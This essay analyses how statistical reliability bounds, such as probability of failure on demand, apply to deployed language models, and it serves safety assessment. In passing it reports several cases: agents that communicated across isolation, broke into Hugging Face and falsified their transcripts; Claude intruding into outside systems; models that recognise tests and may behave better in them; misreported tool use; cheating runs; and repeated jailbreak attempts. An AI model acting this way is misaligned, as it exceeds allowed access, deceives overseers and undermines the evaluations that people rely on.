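Suppose that a model completes 100,000 representative tasks without a severe failure. The 95% upper bound on its pfd is

ln(20)/100,000 = 3.0 × 10^-5.

This bound is a stronger reliability claim than the British nuclear regulator would accept for a single computer-based safety system. But a popular model faces far more demands than a reactor protection system does. At 100 million tasks a day, the bound allows about 3,000 severe failures a day.

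The even-odds result leads to the same conclusion. An observer without prior beliefs who has seen 100,000 clean tasks has a one-half chance of seeing another 100,000, which the public would complete in 86 seconds. Lowering the bound to one failure a day, or 10^-8 per task, takes 300 million clean tasks, or three days of public use, and lowering it to one failure a year takes three years.

Prior beliefs help only if they are already strong. An assessor might be 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10^-8 and want to claim that it is at most 10^-6, which allows 100 failures a day at 100 million tasks a day. By the conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) formula for one environment, 100,000 tasks without a failure raise the guaranteed confidence in that claim from 90% to 90.9%, and reaching 95% takes about 755,000.

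All this assumes that the trials cover every kind of task. If 1% of public use is of a kind nobody tested, the bound must allow for all of it failing. The bound then becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 3.0 × 10^-5, or just over 1%, which allows a million severe failures a day.

### What counts as a demand

A demand on a language model can be defined as a message, a conversation or a whole project, whereas a reactor trip has a clear beginning and end. The model's probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on which definition is used. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) grades one reply at a time. Tunctürk and colleagues count one complete input to a chain of agents as a demand, regardless of what happens inside the chain.

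Suppose that trials support a bound of 3.0 × 10^-5 for each action, and that an agent takes 300 actions to finish a job. The bound for the job would be 0.9% if the actions were independent, but an early mistake changes the files and messages that the agent works with later. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore restrict their method for language models to tasks that each start in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, much as a protection system resets after a trip. They say that long conversations and agents need a fundamentally different model.

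For an agent that keeps a memory, the relevant input may be everything that has happened since its last reset. If so, an agent that runs for a week without a reset faces one week-long demand, and one-hour trials include no demand of that length, however many are run.

### Whether testers can sample real use

Developers have one advantage over the makers of protection systems because they can look at what people asked the previous model. Williams and colleagues, however, used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and requests that other companies' software sends to the model. If any of these involves kinds of task missing from the sample, a claim about all use would include an untested class.

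The mix of tasks also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and the next, although changes to OpenAI's standing instructions for the models may explain part of this. A new ability is harder to allow for because there are no records of its use to sample.

Average scores on standard tests don't solve this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares 15 models on two benchmarks and finds that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Reliability here includes behaving the same way when a task is repeated or slightly altered. The paper also describes agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in deployment.

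### Users who look for failures

Even a perfect sample of ordinary use would not represent people who want the model to fail. Suppose a certain phrasing of a dangerous request always gets the model to comply, and one task in a million in the trials uses it. A run of 100,000 trials has a 90% chance of missing it. If the phrasing then spreads online until one task in 1,000 uses it, a model that handles 100 million tasks a day will fail on 100,000 of them. The phrasing spreads because it works, so an assessor who treats the change in its frequency as accidental will underestimate that change.

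An attacker can also repeat a request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many requests a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of producing the harmful answer. If that chance is one in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

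For misuse, the developer has to know how much effort an attacker would need to find a failure, which the probability of failure on demand (pfd) does not measure.

### Copies that fail together

Thousands of copies of a model may run at once. This doesn't in itself violate the Bernoulli model, but the demands are no longer independent if the outcome of one affects another.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.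 They reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone.

The 700 failures are not independent, because they had a common origin. A test of isolated agents might have produced none of them, but it would have revealed little about what the agents do once they can communicate. If testers run the 100,000 tasks as 100 batches of 1,000 agents and can't show that the agents within a batch were isolated, they may be able to justify counting only 100 independent demands. The 95% bound on the chance that a batch contains a severe failure is then about 3%.

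Repeating the same task raises a similar problem. In the chemical hazard experiment, GPT-5-mini passed all 90 of its runs, but these covered only nine substances. Tunctürk and colleagues put the upper bound on its expected pfd at 3.6% when they counted every run as independent, and at 33.5% when they counted substances instead. Similarly, if the 100,000 clean tasks were 1,000 tasks run 100 times each, the bound could be as high as 3 × 10^-3, or up to 300,000 failures a day.

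Developers sometimes add other models as a safeguard. For their system of three voting models, Tunctürk and colleagues write the pfd as

v + (1 − v)Φ,

where v is the chance that the voting step fails and Φ is the chance that at least two models do. No number of extra models can bring the pfd below v. With v = 5%, the estimate was 8.3% to 10.8%, hardly better than the 8.2% to 12.6% for the second-best model alone. The models may also share a cause of failure, such as the same instructions or overlapping training data. If every failure of the best model has a shared cause, voting can never do better than that model.

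### Whether anyone notices a severe failure

A failure-free record is weak evidence of reliability if failures would have gone unnoticed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a difficult search for such failures. Evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which dated from January and was discovered only in August.

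Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further case as severe. The resulting rate of four incidents in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, is not a useful pfd because all four happened in tests built by one partner and most of the other transcripts came from quite different activities.

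With this many transcripts, other models have to do most of the grading. If the grader misses half of all severe failures, the bound doubles to 6 × 10^-5. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms in 100,000 tasks. At a true failure rate of 3 × 10^-5, those tasks would contain about three real failures, which a tired reviewer could easily dismiss along with the false alarms.

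The transcripts may be wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification, all small-scale. Other failures leave nothing unusual in the transcript. If a model puts a subtle security flaw into a program, the flaw may go unnoticed for months.

### When a model recognises a test

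The premise that q_i is the same in A and B may not hold for a language model, because the model can recognise many tests and may behave better in them. Two requests in the same class by subject and difficulty can then have different pfds because one looks like a test.

Current models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though it is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. One of the main objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, is that the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios. METR concludes that results from such tests are not very informative unless somebody also studies how often the model recognises them and how that affects its behaviour.

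Recognition also defeats the argument from harder tests. With fixed q_i, testers can include so many dangerous requests that X_A is safely above X_B. Suppose that such requests make up half of the tests but only 1% of public use. In the tests, the model fails on one dangerous request in 100,000 and one ordinary request in 10 million, so

X_A = 0.5 × 10^-5 + 0.5 × 10^-7 = 5.05 × 10^-6.

If the same rates held in public use, X_B would be 2.0 × 10^-7, about 25 times lower. But if the model fails on one dangerous request in 1,000 when nothing marks it as a test, then

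X_B = 0.01 × 10^-3 + 0.99 × 10^-7 = 1.01 × 10^-5,

which is twice X_A. Adding more dangerous requests does not restore the margin. Even if every test were a dangerous request, X_A would be only 1.0 × 10^-5. More extreme scenarios could make things worse, since they tend to look more artificial.

The choice of tests therefore no longer supports φ, the confidence that B is no worse than A. The assessor needs separate evidence that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Without that evidence, φ stays low, and even a clean test record can establish little about public use.

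A model that behaves well only in tests fits the worst case for two environments, a system that is almost perfect in A and inadequate in B, which seemed far-fetched for a car. With θ = 0.9, φ = 0.95, an engineering goal of 10^-6 and a required bound of 10^-4, the guaranteed confidence in B is 93.9% after 100,000 clean trials but only 86.2% after a million. This fall is quite reasonable, because a model that recognises every test would pass all million trials, while one that only just meets its goal would have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

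### Tests built from real traffic

If models can recognise artificial tests, one remedy is to use real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, each with the conversation that led up to it, and replace the current model's reply with one written by the new model. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about which tools it used. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release, which can later be checked by grading real traffic in the same way.

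One trial covered four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the actual rates were examined, while those for the earlier releases were made retrospectively.

Three measures of test recognition in GPT-5.2 show how different these conversations are from traditional tests. The last column of the table gives the 95% bound for public use after 100,000 traditional tests without a failure. It is calculated from the measured rates and assumes the worst case, in which the model never fails when it recognises a test.

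| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy, shown the transcript, labels it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% | 2.6 × 10^-3 to 0.95 |
| The model reasons about how it is being monitored or graded | 0.84–76% | 0.12% | 3.0 × 10^-5 to 1.2 × 10^-4 |
| The model states in its reasoning that this is a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | 3.0 × 10^-5 to 4.1 × 10^-5 |

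The bounds are far apart because nobody knows which measure matters. The first measure shows only that a copy can identify a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question. It does not show that the model changes its behaviour whenever it could identify a test. In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The second copy would then label at most 14% of the simulated conversations as tests, which raises the bound by about a tenth at worst.

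The forecasts were fairly good for misbehaviour common enough to measure. Most were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For forbidden content, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor was about as accurate overall, because many of the rates had hardly changed.

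The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

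Such checks give an assessor a measured value of K, the factor by which a pfd may rise within a class. No measured value was available for trains. With K = 21, 100,000 failure-free replies would support a bound of 6.3 × 10^-4. The assessor still has to assume that K is no larger for severe failures than for the more frequent ones that OpenAI could count.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems also risks the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When shown a real and a simulated session, a third model at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had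 the original session, a copy of the code, a database of earlier results and read-only access to network services.

People outside OpenAI can't use its traffic. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic.

None of these methods can be relied on to catch very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. At 100 million tasks a day, that failure would happen about ten times a day.

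### Forecasts of rare behaviour from small samples

A test without a failure counts as one success, however close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating the chance that a given request produces the harmful answer, even if it did not do so in the test. They call this the elicitation probability and can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

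Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the task is to predict how high these will be in a larger sample. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln Q(n)),

and assume that for large n the score rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release. Statistical theory about extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line, though it does not guarantee one.

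In practice, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. The values of −ln Q are then 13.8 and 9.2, which gives a factor of 1.5. Dividing by that factor twice more gives 6.1 and 4.1, so one request in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should have one above 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests can therefore warn of harmful answers in deployment even though it might not have produced any itself.

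Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

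This forecast is useful as an early warning, but it is too low a third of the time, so it is not an upper bound and a safety claim can't rest on it. The method also extrapolates by assuming a shape for the distribution of the rarest cases, where there are no data, and CBI is designed to avoid this kind of assumption. Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, so the method extends a claim about A to more demands but does not transfer it to B.

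Other researchers try to find examples of the rare failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) measures how efficiently a method can generate realistic transcripts in which a model shows some unwanted behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tests beats a simple baseline that samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, the sampling alone would take a lot of compute.

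### How safety cases for AI models express confidence

Developers now combine such evidence in safety cases or similar reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihood in words. It describes severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about as "very unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The report supports this claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training process and the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes from each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

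Whether these arguments make severe misalignment "very unlikely" depends on probabilities that are not stated. Suppose the other arguments leave a 20% chance of severe misalignment, and the alignment assessment then finds nothing. If the assessment would catch nine in ten misaligned models, the chance falls to 2.4%. If it would catch half, the chance falls to 11%. If a misaligned model would recognise the assessment and always pass it, the chance stays at 20%.

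Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They give less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They are also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In the example above, this means that nobody knows whether the assessment catches nine in ten or far fewer.

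The argument from limited ability resembles the backup arguments that Bishop and colleagues recommend. It supports a weaker claim, that the model could not do catastrophic harm even if it were misaligned, and it needs no pfd. The argument stops being valid as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

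METR's earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, from March 2026, relies partly on a proven-in-use argument. METR agrees that the risk was very low, but says it would be less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. At 100 million tasks a day, three such weeks would give a bound of 1.4 × 10^-9 per task, far lower than trials could support. But the bound covers only failures that somebody would have noticed and reported. It is also weak evidence about use inside Anthropic, where a model may have more access and do different work.

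Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be very unlikely to have dangerous aims. METR was more sceptical, because it thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the old model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the new one. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not run or checked the two sets in the same way.

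None of these attempts uses CBI. The closest method is that of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, which uses a set of priors. In the version Tunctürk and colleagues used, however, every prior in the set has the same mathematical form, and the computer tries 32 of them. The highest pfd it finds is therefore not the worst case over all priors that fit the assessor's beliefs. Tunctürk and colleagues also report ranges only for the expected pfd.

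Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also reason cautiously from Bayesian beliefs, but they do so for each action while the system is running. They prefer this approach because evaluations that find nothing wrong give no guarantee. Their guardrail compares many theories of how the world works and selects the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. If a theory with probability 0.9 predicts a 0.1% chance of harm and one with probability 0.1 predicts 20%, the products are 0.0009 and 0.02. The guardrail therefore uses 20%, where ordinary averaging would give 2.1%, and can block the action. With enough independent data, the selected theory's estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, if the true theory is among those compared. How to build such a guardrail in practice is still an open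 problem.

### Whether numbers would help

The best reason to quantify these claims is that words conceal their scale. "Very unlikely" could describe a pfd of 3 × 10^-5, and few readers would guess that this allows 3,000 severe failures a day. Numbers also make a claim checkable. OpenAI discovered its 21-fold error only because it had written down a forecast. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how often a model would have to misbehave for this to count as a sign of dangerous aims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders cannot properly verify safety claims unless companies make them in a structured, standard form.

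The CBI formula can also show how little the trials contribute. Suppose a company claims 95% confidence that there will be no more than one severe failure a day, and offers 100,000 clean trials as evidence. Solving the formula for θ gives 0.95, so the company must have been 95% confident before the first trial. A regulator could then spend less time on the trials and ask about the reasons for that confidence.

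One argument against applying this approach to frontier language models is that they have no long record of similar products from which to derive θ. Each model stays in service for only months and differs from its predecessors in ways that even its developers do not fully understand. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Any θ for that risk would be a personal judgement expressed as a number.

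People also tend to drop a number's conditions when they repeat it. "No more than three in 100,000" is correct if the tasks are independent and representative, the grader is reliable, no users are hostile, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A press release would probably give only the figure. The company usually chooses the test tasks and can lower the figure by adding easy ones.

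These objections are much stronger for catastrophic failures than for misbehaviour that turns up several times in 100,000 ordinary conversations. A developer can forecast the rate of such misbehaviour, release the model in stages and correct the forecast within days. A catastrophic failure may never have occurred in any model, so there may be no rate to check. For these failures, a regulator would learn less from a figure of 10^-8 than from METR's verdict, which at least gives the models' limited abilities as the main reason for thinking them safe.
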